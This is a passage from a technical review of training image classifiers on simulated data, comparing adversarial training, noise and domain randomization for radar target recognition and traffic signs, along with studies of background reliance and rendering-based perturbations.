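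These figures depend partly on measured images, because Inkawhich and colleagues tried perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and reported the result for whichever did best on the measured data. Averaging over 100 runs removes most of the luck from this choice, but a developer without measured images cannot choose the limit this way.

The noise was also much larger than the adversarial perturbations. When Kim and colleagues repeated the noise training, they followed Inkawhich and colleagues in using a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 102/255, nearly 13 times the largest adversarial limit of 8/255. If the original experiments used similar noise, they show that strong random noise can help as much as a small worst-case perturbation, but not that random noise limited to 8/255 would.

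Noise remains attractive because it needs no extra gradient calculation, and other researchers have also found that it helps on SAMPLE. Kim and colleagues trained eight networks on the same 806 images. Strong noise raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average, nearly as much as Inkawhich and colleagues had found, but the gain ranged from 0.8 to 30 points depending on the network.

### A less exact simulation

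SAMPLE may be an unusually easy test. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) say in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that SAMPLE's simulated images match the measured ones more closely than a military user could expect. SAMPLE's developers modelled the same vehicles that the radar had imaged and added details using notes and photographs from the measurements. They also shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart. This requires knowing which vehicle is in the image, which the classifier is supposed to determine.

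Camus and colleagues therefore produced a less exact training set with MOCEM, a simulator that their employer, Scalian, develops for the French defence ministry. They downloaded one ready-made computer model for each of the ten MSTAR classes and simulated it in half-degree steps through a full circle, at three viewing heights, which gave 21,600 images in total. The models contain many errors. The bulldozer's blade is raised, although it rests on the ground in the MSTAR photograph. One truck is 40 cm too long and has no front winch. The turret of an anti-aircraft vehicle points the wrong way, and a wooden log on the vehicle's back has the reflectivity of metal.

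With this training set, Camus and colleagues repeated the techniques from *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* on ResNet18, training 50 networks for each setting and testing them on MSTAR. They combined Gaussian noise with dropout, which switches off some of the network's internal units at random during training. They also ran every test with and without random shifts, which move the vehicle by up to five pixels in each direction. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

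| Technique | Without shifts | With random shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training | 27.2 | 54.5 |
| Gaussian noise and dropout | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 21.9 | 36.9 |

Adversarial training was the best single technique in both columns, but 27.2% is a poor result when guessing would give about 10%. Shifting the vehicles helped more than adversarial training did. Adversarial training also helped more when combined with shifts, adding 11.4 points rather than 3.7. Noise with dropout lowered accuracy by 13 points when the images were shifted, and by more than 17 when added to adversarial training.

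All the networks learned the simulated images well, so their training results did not indicate how badly they would do on measured ones. This is a serious problem for a developer who has no measured images. Noise with dropout had given excellent results on SAMPLE, and only a test on measured images would have shown that it made this classifier worse.

### When noise and worst-case perturbations diverge

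The reversal may occur because the value of random noise depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the vehicle's simulated signature is right and the main error is that the ground is too smooth, noise adds roughly what is missing. If the simulator puts the turret in the wrong place, noise does not correct the error. An adversarial perturbation may help more then, because it weakens whatever details the classifier currently relies on, including false ones.

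Camus and colleagues made two further comparisons that help test this explanation. They undid the alignment of the measured SAMPLE images and added MSTAR images of two vehicles in variants that SAMPLE's computer models do not match. They tested networks on all ten classes of this modified set and, in a separate experiment, on the five classes that SAMPLE shares with MSTAR. The table below gives the results for ResNet18 alongside those for the original SAMPLE and MOCEM. Where there are two figures, the second is with random shifts.

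| Training images | Test images | Computer models that match the real vehicles | Adversarial training | Noise and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | original SAMPLE | nearly all | 76.8 | 88.3 |
| SAMPLE | modified SAMPLE, ten classes | about 75% | 39.7 / 47.8 | 46.9 / 56.3 |
| SAMPLE | modified SAMPLE, five classes | about 60% | 35.3 / 54.6 | 43.4 / 42.4 |
| MOCEM | MSTAR | probably few | 27.2 / 54.5 | 21.0 / 30.0 |

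With random shifts, the results broadly fit the explanation. Noise with dropout scores 8.5 points higher than adversarial training when three quarters of the models match, but 12 points lower when 60% match and 24 points lower with MOCEM. Without shifts, noise with dropout scores higher in every comparison except the one with MOCEM.

The comparisons differ in other ways, though. The five-class experiment used only 386 training images, while the MOCEM experiment used many more, from all directions. Camus and colleagues also never tested noise without dropout, so dropout may have caused some of the harm. Inkawhich and colleagues tested noise alone and found it about equal to adversarial training. The safest conclusion is that the two techniques can be equally good when the simulator is accurate, and that noise with dropout is riskier when the simulator's accuracy is unknown.

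The brightness of the simulated ground may also explain the MOCEM result. Camus and colleagues separately tested four brightness levels, and the best was close to the MSTAR average. The first table appears to use this level, since the figures for ordinary training match. Ordinary training with shifts gave 43.1% at this level and 25.5% with the darkest ground. If the ground already looked about right, strong noise would have made the training images less like the measured ones.

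Kim and colleagues also found that noise sometimes lowered accuracy. They trained networks on all the simulated SAMPLE images and tested them on measured SAMPLE vehicles pasted onto other measured backgrounds. Noise still helped six of the eight networks, but it lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 76.0% for ResNet18 and from 82.7% to 78.7% for a network designed for radar.

The best result on the ten-class modified SAMPLE test was 66.1%, from adversarial training combined with noise, dropout and shifts. The result fell to 56.3% without adversarial training and to 47.8% without noise and dropout. Noise and adversarial training therefore correct partly different errors, at least when most of the vehicle models are right.

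### Adding adversarial training to domain randomization

Noise of a fixed kind is a crude way to vary a radar image. Camus and colleagues replaced it with domain randomization, which changes physical properties of the simulation. For every image in every pass through the training set, their program draws new values for

- the sharpness of the radar image, from about 0.2 to 0.35 metres in each direction,
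- the brightness of the ground, over a range of 15 decibels (a factor of about 30 in power), and the distribution of that brightness,
- the radar's thermal noise, over a range of 10 decibels,
- the position of the vehicle, by up to five pixels each way.

The program also randomly erases half of the points on the vehicle that are brighter than half the maximum. This resembles a part of the real vehicle being missing or pointing in another direction. Adversarial perturbation is then applied to the randomized image.

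An ablation measured what each component adds on MSTAR, again with 50 trained networks per row:

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 with the best ground brightness | 23.5 |
| + random shifts | 43.1 |
| + the rest of the domain randomization | 50.5 |
| + adversarial training | 66.7 |
| DenseNet121 in place of ResNet18 | 73.4 |
| + averaging over ten networks | 74.2 |
| + averaging over shifted copies of each test image | 75.3 |

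Adversarial training adds 16.2 points and removes about a third of the remaining errors. This is the strongest outside evidence that worst-case perturbation helps a classifier trained on simulated images. It also comes closer than Jin and Rinard's experiments to separating the effect of searching for the worst case from the effect of extra variation, because the randomized images already vary in noise, ground and target signature, and the perturbation still adds more points than those changes did. The ablation does not include a full control, which would add random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones.

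Adversarial training and domain randomization seem to complement each other. Adversarial training added 11.4 points with shifted images on a fixed ground and 16.2 points with fully randomized ones. If it only duplicated the effect of domain randomization, the gain should have been smaller with full randomization. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because Camus and colleagues used a different version of adversarial training in each case.

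Domain randomization also helps more than the 7.4 points in the table suggest, because that row starts from the best of the four ground levels, which a developer would not know to choose. Starting from the darkest level, the gain is 25 points. For this system, randomly varying the simulator's settings mostly protects against a wrong guess about the scene, while the perturbation seems to correct errors that remain when the guess is right.

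The larger network gains another 6.7 points. Camus and colleagues suggest that the randomization and perturbations make the task more complicated, so the network needs more capacity. Jin and Rinard's five-layer traffic-sign network may also have been too small to benefit fully, although nobody has tested this.

The full system reached 75.3% accuracy, about 21 points above the 54.5% that adversarial training reached with shifts alone. Its accuracy varies widely between vehicles, from 47.6% for the BRDM-2, a Soviet scout car, to 95.9% for the 2S1, a self-propelled gun.

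Classifiers trained on measured MSTAR images can reach about 95% accuracy, but they are trained and tested on the same individual vehicles. When Camus and colleagues trained on one variant of the T-72 tank and tested on others, accuracy on the tank fell from 93.4% to 71.6%. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, it fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. The system trained on simulated images got 77.2% and 80.2% on the same two classes. These results show that some of the apparent gap between simulated and measured images comes from differences between individual vehicles. They do not show that simulated images are better than measured ones, because the system trained on simulated images had the advantage of adversarial training and domain randomization.

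### Why one gradient step and an L2 limit worked better

Camus and colleagues used a different form of adversarial training from that of Jin and Rinard and from that of Inkawhich and colleagues. They got better results with FGSM, which takes a single step, than with PGD, which Inkawhich and colleagues had run for 50 steps. An L2 limit of 2 also worked better than an L-infinity limit.

The preference for FGSM is surprising because PGD normally finds more damaging perturbations. Camus and colleagues note that other researchers have sometimes found FGSM better even for defence against attacks. Measured images are not attacks, so we have less reason to expect the most damaging perturbation to be the most useful one for closing the synthetic-to-real gap. The result is also evidence against the covering argument, in which accuracy on real images follows from correct answers everywhere in a neighbourhood.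 If that were the main mechanism, a more thorough search should have helped. FGSM also takes far less computation than a 50-step search.

The L2 limit changes the shape of the perturbation. Under an L-infinity limit, a single step moves every pixel by the same amount. The usual L2 version moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2}$$

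In the four-pixel example with weights of 3, −2, 4 and −1, the sizes of the changes would be in the ratio 3:2:4:1 instead of being equal, so the pixels that affect the classifier's output most would change the most.

An L2 limit may suit radar images because it allows large changes to a few pixels, and the simulator's errors are also concentrated. A missing fuel barrel, for example, changes a few bright pixels by a large amount and leaves most of the image unchanged. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 2 is enough to change four pixels from black to white, or 16 pixels by half the range. The same norm spread evenly over a 128 by 128 image would change each pixel by only about 4/255. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows more change in total but could never erase a bright point. Occlusion in photographs is also a large change to part of the image, so an L2 limit might be worth trying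 on traffic signs, as long as the changes do not erase a digit.

Accuracy on simulated images did not reveal failures on measured ones, so Camus and colleagues probably used measured images to choose FGSM and the L2 limit. If so, the 16.2 points somewhat overstate what a developer could expect when choosing these settings before testing on measured images.

### Better simulators with the same training method

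The same group still uses adversarial training. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared MOCEM with Salsa, a newer Scalian simulator. MOCEM searches the computer model for shapes that produce strong echoes, such as right-angled corners, and calculates each echo from a formula. Salsa traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle. The vehicle models, the materials and the training program, ADASCA, were the same for both, and accuracy on MSTAR was

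- 80.6% with MOCEM images,
- 86.4% with Salsa images,
- 87.9% with both.

The MOCEM result was already better than in 2022, which Camus and colleagues attribute to simulating the images at a finer resolution before applying the radar's blur. The two simulators still differ by 5.8 points, so the choice of simulator evidently matters even with adversarial training and domain randomization. Many of the remaining errors are understandable. With both simulators, the classifier mistook a fifth of the T-72 images for the T-62, a tank of similar shape and size.

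They also report a single-blind test with different vehicles and a different radar, in which the people who simulated the images and trained the classifiers had never seen the measured test images. The results were similar, which partly addresses the worry about tuning on MSTAR, but they give no accuracy for this test.

Outside this group, the best result on MSTAR from simulated images alone seems to be lower, at almost 71%. Camus and colleagues cite this result from 2025 work by Delhommé and colleagues, who randomly varied the points that reflect the radar pulse in MOCEM images.

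Radar pulses bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, producing echoes that depend on how rough the ground is. In the latest study, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with FGSM and domain randomization on simulations that differed only in these echoes. Accuracy on MSTAR was 77.9% without the echoes, 79.4% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3% and 86.4% with nine kinds of rough ground. Better physics can therefore add up to 8.5 points even when the network already trains on adversarial perturbations, which change pixels without modelling radar and so do not replace a missing physical effect.

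A developer will rarely know how rough the real ground is, so Camus and colleagues picked one of the nine surfaces at random each time an image came up in training. Single networks trained this way averaged 86.5%, as good as with the best individual surface, and an ensemble of five reached 87%. The extra simulations are quick to run. Salsa can produce 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, whereas the 2022 MOCEM set took two weeks on two ordinary computers. Finer simulation does not always help. Tracing one ray per square centimetre gave 85%, and tracing a hundred times as many gave no improvement.

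Camus and colleagues also used adversarial perturbations to imitate the gap between synthetic and real images. To test the effect of unfamiliar ground, they simulated new test images and attacked them to make them differ more from the training images. Networks trained on a single surface lost about 3.7 points when the ground changed. Networks trained on all nine surfaces averaged 93.6% across the attacked sets, while their ensemble scored 87% on the measured images in MSTAR. The attacked images were still easier than measured ones, perhaps because the networks had trained on similar perturbations. Developers could use such images to compare training methods, but the results are not a reliable forecast of accuracy in the field.

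Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 study includes an ablation of adversarial training. Adversarial training added 16.2 points with images from the 2022 version of MOCEM, but nobody appears to have published how much it adds with images from Salsa. The gain could well be smaller with Salsa, because a more accurate simulator leaves fewer errors to correct.

*Combining SAR Simulators* and its companion papers classify images that contain one vehicle each. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) extends the training program to finding vehicles in larger scenes. It reports that a model trained on vehicles simulated with MOCEM was almost 90% accurate on measured vehicles pasted onto measured backgrounds.

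### What now works best on SAMPLE

On SAMPLE, the leading recent methods do not use adversarial perturbations. Kim and colleagues improved on adding noise alone by treating the ground and the vehicle differently. They model each image's brightness values as a mixture of three bell curves. The two darker curves mostly represent ground and shadow, and the brightest mostly represents the vehicle. For each training image, their program adds noise, then randomly changes the average of the two darker curves by up to 60% and their spread by up to 40%. It does not change the brightest curve, because large changes to it removed the bright points that identify the vehicle.

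For ResNet18, accuracy was 52.5% with ordinary training, 61.8% with strong noise alone, 90.2% with the changes to the darker curves alone and 94.7% with both. The full method also gave the best result for the other seven networks. The reasoning resembles the argument for a loose limit on changes to the background and a tight one on changes to the object, but here the changes are random and the program needs no map of the vehicle. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial training, so it is not clear whether a worst-case search would improve the results. They chose the strength of the noise after trying five values.

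*IRASNet* (2024) reports 97.4%, the highest of these results on SAMPLE. It trains the network to locate the vehicle and its shadow and to suppress the ground in its internal features. Its "adversarial learning" resembles domain-adversarial training and does not search for damaging pixel changes. Much of the accuracy comes from the augmented training images, since an ordinary ResNet18 trained on them reached 96.3%. The difference was larger in a harder comparison that covered more viewing angles, 96.7% against 91.3%.

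These scores are about ten points higher than the best on MSTAR, but the tests are too different to rank the methods. SAMPLE's vehicle models match the measured vehicles, and its images cover a narrow range of viewing directions. In *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues trained an ordinary network on simulated SAMPLE images and tested it on MSTAR images of the five classes the datasets share. It classified 64.4% correctly. A developer with imperfect vehicle models should want tests on images like those from MOCEM before relying on noise or the newer SAMPLE methods.

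Another approach applies the adversarial search to the simulation's settings. In *Adversarial physics-based augmentations for robust training using synthetic data*, Clark, Walters and Zelnio (2024) search during training for difficult variations of the background and the sensor, and test the resulting classifiers on measured images. This would combine the two techniques that worked best for Camus and colleagues, since every perturbed image would be one that a radar could in principle produce.

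Researchers could test the dependence on simulator accuracy directly by distorting an accurate vehicle model in small steps. Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) did the first half of this experiment in *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*. They randomly moved the corner points of a computer model, simulated radar images from it and measured the effect on recognition. In other tests, they varied noise and dropout along with the proportion of measured training images. The second half would be to train with noise and with adversarial perturbations at each level of distortion. This would show where one outperforms the other, without the differences in classes and viewing angles that complicate existing comparisons.

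Even a few measured images can help more than any of these techniques. Raeker and colleagues trained a network on about 45 measured MSTAR images, and it classified 77.2% of the test images correctly. Training it first on the simulated SAMPLE images and then on the same measured ones raised accuracy to 90.6%. Unlabelled measured images can also help. *Boosting SAR ATR with simulated data* (2026) uses them for domain adaptation, with the network's own predictions as provisional labels.

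## Whether the trained classifier relies on the object or the background

A classifier can recognise a speed-limit sign by its digits or by something that usually surrounds such signs, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. If it relies on the surroundings, it may fail when they change. Jin and Rinard wanted a classifier that depends only on the sign, so they tested theirs by attacking the background and mapping the pixels that influenced each answer. However, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on backgrounds.

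### An attack on the background alone

Jin and Rinard's attack on synthetic images keeps the sign's pixels fixed while PGD searches for background changes that make the classifier misidentify the sign. The limit on how much each background pixel can change ranges from 0, where nothing changes, to 255/255, where the pixel can take any value. A person can still read the sign at every limit, and a classifier that used only the sign would be equally accurate at every limit.

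Jin and Rinard ran PGD from two starting backgrounds, the usual random one and the previous image. Using the previous image puts the sign in front of an older sign, as in their training program. They attacked the five classifiers from the ablation and a sixth, real2sim, which has the same architecture but was trained on GTSRB's real photographs.

Starting the search from the previous image gave lower or very similar accuracy in every comparison. With this start and a limit of 255/255, only the full method kept what Jin and Rinard call "passable accuracy", although on photographs the versions with only the perturbation or only the reused backgrounds had been within 10 points of the full method. Real2sim did worst relative to its ordinary performance. It classifies 98% of the test photographs correctly, but it was already less accurate on unaltered drawings, and its accuracy fell quickly to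 zero as the limit rose, whichever start the search used.

At 255/255, the search can reach every possible background from either start, so wherever the random start left accuracy higher, it must have missed some damaging backgrounds. A better search might find still more, so the full method's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst background. The attack also resembles the full method's own training, so a different kind of difficult background might be a harder test.

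### Using the background and being misled by it

Jin and Rinard suggest that classifiers trained on photographs can rely too much on context. Real2sim's collapse is weak evidence for this, because ordinarily trained networks tend to fail against PGD no matter which part of the image it changes. For example, in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) trained VGG-19 on GTSRB photographs. A ten-step PGD attack on the whole image, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, reduced its accuracy from 98.0% to 18.7%.

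The results for the ablation classifiers support the same conclusion. Even the baseline was trained with a fresh random background for each image, so the background carried no information about the sign. It still failed at the largest limit with the harder start. A network that detects digits and red rims anywhere in the image can also detect similar shapes that an attacker draws in the trees. The attack can't distinguish this weakness from having learned to guess the sign from the scenery. Replacing the background with ordinary scenery would better test whether the network does that.

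Vaishnavi and colleagues also blacked out everything except the sign and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Photographs | Training | Unaltered | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | ordinary | 98.0 | 18.7 |
| Sign only | ordinary | 98.0 | 38.4 |
| Whole | adversarial | 89.5 | 55.3 |
| Sign only | adversarial | 91.2 | 64.6 |

A network evidently doesn't need the background to recognise these signs, but the network trained on whole photographs may still have used it. The improvement under attack is also hard to interpret, because the attack on the masked images could change only the pixels marked as sign, about a quarter of the total.

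On everyday objects from MS-COCO, another collection of photographs, removing the background raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.2 points with ordinary training and by 11.4 points with adversarial training. Backgrounds seem to reduce accuracy more in adversarial training, perhaps because the network relies on them more or because it must learn to resist changes to more pixels.

Real2sim was also at a disadvantage because it was tested on drawings, which were unfamiliar to it. Attacking the backgrounds of real photographs would be a fairer test. Masks like these would make that possible, though the program that made them for GTSRB was imperfect.

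### What heatmaps can establish

Jin and Rinard also compared the full method with real2sim using Guided Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that raised the score of a chosen class. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and adds them up. It keeps only the positive values, which form a coarse heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by a finer map of gradients at individual pixels.

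On GTSRB test photographs, the maps for the full method concentrated on recognisable parts of the signs, while those for real2sim were diffuse and hard to interpret. This agrees with the result of the background attack, which was not tested on real photographs. But the published maps cover only a few examples, and the two classifiers also differ in their training images, their backgrounds and the use of PGD, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the perturbation.

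A more basic problem is that adversarial training tends to make gradient maps look cleaner. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it gives networks gradients that match what people see in an image, but their own tests found that such networks relied more on backgrounds. A classifier with a clean gradient map can therefore still be misled by a new background.

The same caution applies to SmoothGrad, which radar researchers have used to inspect their classifiers. It produces a map by averaging the gradient with respect to the pixels over many noisy copies of one image. Training with noise or adversarial perturbations already smooths the gradient, so the map may improve even if the classifier still uses the same parts of the image. In radar images, a vehicle's shadow lies on the ground but depends on the vehicle's shape, so a bright area of the map outside the vehicle isn't necessarily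 a mistake.

Both kinds of map describe how the classifier responds near one image. They can suggest that a classifier is using a tree or the edge of a shadow, but confirming this requires changing that region and measuring accuracy over many images.

### Why adversarial training can favour spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues explain the increased reliance on backgrounds with a model that predicts a number Y from a list of features X:

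$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}} \rangle + W$$

The features follow a Gaussian distribution, and W is independent Gaussian noise. The best weights, θᵒᵖᵗ, are nonzero only for the "core" features, which correspond to the object. The remaining features are "spurious". They may be correlated with the core features, as scenery is with some objects, but they don't improve the predictions of a model that already has the core features.

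When the loss is the squared error and the perturbation has an Lₚ limit of ε, the expected worst-case loss has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} (Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta \rangle)^2\Big] = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the average squared error without any perturbation, c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁². The exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ‖θ‖_q is the largest absolute weight under an L1 limit, the L2 norm of the weights under an L2 limit, and the sum of their absolute values under an L-infinity limit. Training can therefore result in a somewhat larger error without perturbation if that makes ‖θ‖_q smaller.

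Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature that nearly copies it. The model can put all its weight on the core feature or split it evenly. If the spurious feature has three times the scale, a weight of one third on it gives about the same prediction. The worst perturbation can then shift the prediction by these amounts:

| Core and spurious weights | L1 limit | L2 limit | L-infinity limit |
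|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| 0.5 and 0.5, equal scales | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε |
| 0 and 1/3, spurious scale three times larger | 0.33ε | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

L1 and L2 limits cap the total perturbation across all features, so spreading the model's weight over more features weakens the attack. An L-infinity limit caps the perturbation of each feature separately, so spreading the weight doesn't help. Adversarial training still encourages the model to use a spurious feature with a larger scale, because a small weight is enough to use it and a perturbation of size ε barely changes it.

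Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2 limits, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with ε. Under an L-infinity limit, the model used the spurious features only after their scale exceeded that of the core features. When the researchers changed the correlations between the features, a model trained on all five was consistently more vulnerable than one trained on only the core features.

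They also showed that a strong spurious clue can make a classifier more resistant to attack. In CIFAR-10 photographs, they raised the red channel by 64 out of 255 for half the classes and the green channel by the same amount for the other half. Up to 95% of images got the tint that matched their class, and the rest got the opposite one. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate ordinarily trained networks were under attack, as long as the test images followed the same pattern. A small perturbation can alter the fine details of an animal much more easily than it can remove a tint this strong.

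The theory is limited for images because it treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, although a colour may belong to both the object and an accidental pattern. It also describes the expected loss rather than what a network learns from a finite training set.

### Measurements on photographs

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets from Salman and colleagues' collection, the source of the networks that had transferred well to new tasks. Ten were trained with L2 limits from 0.25 to 5, and ten with L-infinity limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. All 20 were trained on ImageNet photographs, whose backgrounds contain information about the label. Xiao and colleagues had shown this by training networks on backgrounds alone and finding that these networks classified images much better than chance.

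One test compares two versions of the nine-class ImageNet set. Both put each object on a new background, from the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures the effect of a misleading background. This drop was larger than with ordinary training for nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with an L2 limit, but for only five of the ten with an L-infinity limit. A ResNet50 with an L2 limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinarily trained network.

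A second test, Waterbirds, uses images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained a new final layer on this set. Switching the backgrounds then lowered accuracy more for all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L-infinity-trained ones than for ordinary networks. In both tests, the effect mostly grew with the perturbation limit.

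Moayeri and colleagues also added noise separately to the object and the background. Adversarial training under an L2 limit made accuracy less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise on the background. Under an L-infinity limit, this happened in a ten-class task but not in the original 1,000-class task. They suspect that background clues have a smaller scale when there are so many classes, because a small change can make one class's background resemble another's.

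Lower overall accuracy could explain part of these results. *Corner Cases* (2025), which examines how the size and position of objects affect recognition, cites a finding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. The ResNet50 trained with an L2 limit of 5 classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training. But an L-infinity limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy further, to 54.5%, and L-infinity training generally had a weaker effect on reliance on backgrounds, so the norm seems to matter separately from accuracy.

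Results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes, also fit the theory. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy there than their ImageNet results would predict. They had no extra loss on blurred or noisy images, which keep the link between object and background intact. But ObjectNet tests backgrounds less directly because it also changes the viewpoint, and a chair seen from above may be hard to recognize against any background.

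Other networks gave similar results, except that L-infinity training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some wider ResNets. The theory explains why such training might leave a spurious feature unused, but not why a network would use it less than after ordinary training.

### Whether the objection applies to rendered images

Whether a classifier trained on rendered images relies on the background depends on whether the background predicts the label. If the background is independent of the object in the linear model, setting all the background weights to zero lowers the ordinary error and can't increase ‖θ‖_q. The best adversarially trained model therefore gives the background no weight under any norm or perturbation limit.

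Jin and Rinard's program meets this condition before the perturbation, because its random permutation is equally likely to put an older stop sign behind any of the 43 signs. If PGD also changes the background, it adds a little information about the label, because it searches for changes that lower the correct class's score. The search is repeated against each new version of the classifier, so the classifier would probably find this information hard to use. On the whole, the findings of Moayeri and colleagues don't undermine the traffic-sign result.

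The conclusion could reverse if a developer used the same perturbation settings with backgrounds that predict the label. On the literal reading of Jin and Rinard's limit, PGD changes only the sign. Adversarial training then penalises the classifier for using the object but not the background, which would push it towards any background clue. With limits of 4/255 on the object and 16/255 on the background, the weighted penalty favours a background clue over an equally predictive object clue only if the background clue's scale is more than four times larger. A loose background limit is therefore safer when the backgrounds might not be random.

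A simulator can easily let the background reveal the label, for example by placing motorway signs only beside motorways. Backgrounds in real photographs can also reveal it. To detect this, a developer can remove the objects, train a classifier on the backgrounds alone, and see whether it beats guessing, as Xiao and colleagues did on ImageNet. With 43 equally common signs, guessing is right 2.3% of the time. If the classifier does much better, the developer can mix backgrounds across classes, as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* does for photographs.

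Sielemann and colleagues chose the surroundings of each rendered sign at random, which should remove most such clues. They also supply a mask of each sign, so researchers could repeat the background attack on much more realistic images than Jin and Rinard's.

Radar needs particular care because Camus and colleagues got their best results with an L2 limit, the kind that more consistently increased reliance on spurious features. Their program randomizes the brightness of the ground and the vehicle's position for each image, so neither should predict the class. Someone who used the L2 limit but simulated a different ground for each vehicle would lose this protection.

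Recent work gives reasons to examine both the training images and the training method. *Corner Cases* cites evidence that reliance on spurious features depends more on the data than on how a model is trained. But *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) starts from the conclusion that adversarial training can make a model less robust when correlations change.

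*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) finds a similar problem in inverse adversarial training, which also uses perturbations that make the classifier more confident in the correct answer. Strengthening these perturbations increased the overlap between the network's Grad-CAM maps and the background more than in standard adversarial training. But suppressing every background feature went too far, because some context helped recognition. Context keeps helping only if it stays the same when the classifier is used, and a developer who trains without real images can't check that.

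Random backgrounds also don't stop the classifier from relying on spurious features of the object itself. Each of Jin and Rinard's classes comes from a single drawing, so the exact width of a border or shape of a digit in that drawing may predict the class perfectly in training but vary on real signs. The perturbation makes only faint features of this kind unreliable. If the classifier depends on a stronger one, neither the background attack nor a heatmap centred on the sign would reveal it. A test would need several drawings of each sign, with some held back from training.

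## Worst-case changes to lighting, occluders and style instead of pixel values

A small limit on pixel changes makes only faint features unreliable, while a large one lets the search erase the digits that define a sign. Several groups have tried to avoid this trade-off by allowing large changes, but only ones that a camera might record. If the renderer leaves out shading and occlusion, the program can search for the most damaging lighting or obstacle and train on the resulting images.

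Let p be the list of settings from which the renderer makes an image, such as the direction of the light or the position of an obstacle. The inner problem of adversarial training then becomes

$$\max_{\delta p \,\in\, S} \; L(\theta, \mathrm{Render}(p+\delta p), y)$$

where S is the set of allowed changes to the settings. Moving a lamp can change thousands of pixel values by far more than 4/255, yet a "30" sign still reads "30". The price is knowledge. A developer has to know which effect is missing, describe it with adjustable settings and choose a range for each of them.

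### How a renderer supplies gradients for light and shape

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to whatever it changes. The classifier supplies the gradient with respect to the pixels. A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel responds to the scene's settings, and the chain rule combines the two. For an image I and lighting settings U,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U}$$

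Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a fast renderer of this kind. It describes the light arriving from all directions with 49 numbers per colour channel, each of which scales a smooth pattern on a sphere (a spherical harmonic). For a matt surface, the value of a pixel is

$$I = \rho \sum_k U_k\, G_k(\mathbf{n})$$

where ρ is the surface's own colour, **n** is the direction it faces and each Gₖ is a known function of that direction. The derivative with respect to Uₖ is just ρGₖ(**n**), so the lighting gradient costs little to compute.

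For example, suppose a ball covers two pixels, each with value 0.8(a + bn), where a is the overall brightness, b is how much more light comes from the right, and n is −0.5 for the left pixel and 0.5 for the right one. If the classifier's score is three times the left pixel minus twice the right, raising b by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2. Each pixel changes by about 10 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, well over a limit of 4, but the image still looks like a lit ball.

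The renderer handles shape similarly. It represents an object as a mesh of triangles, and moving a corner tilts the neighbouring triangles, which changes how much light they reflect. But worst-case shapes depended heavily on the viewpoint. When Liu and colleagues optimized a shape to fool a classifier from five camera positions, it fooled it from only 3.6% of new positions, while a worst-case light succeeded from 64.2%. Light is probably more useful to perturb in training, since it exposes a weakness that persists when the camera moves.

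The renderer is seriously limited for traffic signs. It models only light that travels straight from a distant source to the surface, so the search can never produce a shadow, such as that of a branch. A flat sign faces the same way at every point, so the sum in the formula is the same everywhere on it. Any change of lighting therefore multiplies each colour channel by a constant across the whole sign, which Jin and Rinard's colour jitter and exposure changes already roughly do.

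### A test on photographs of oranges

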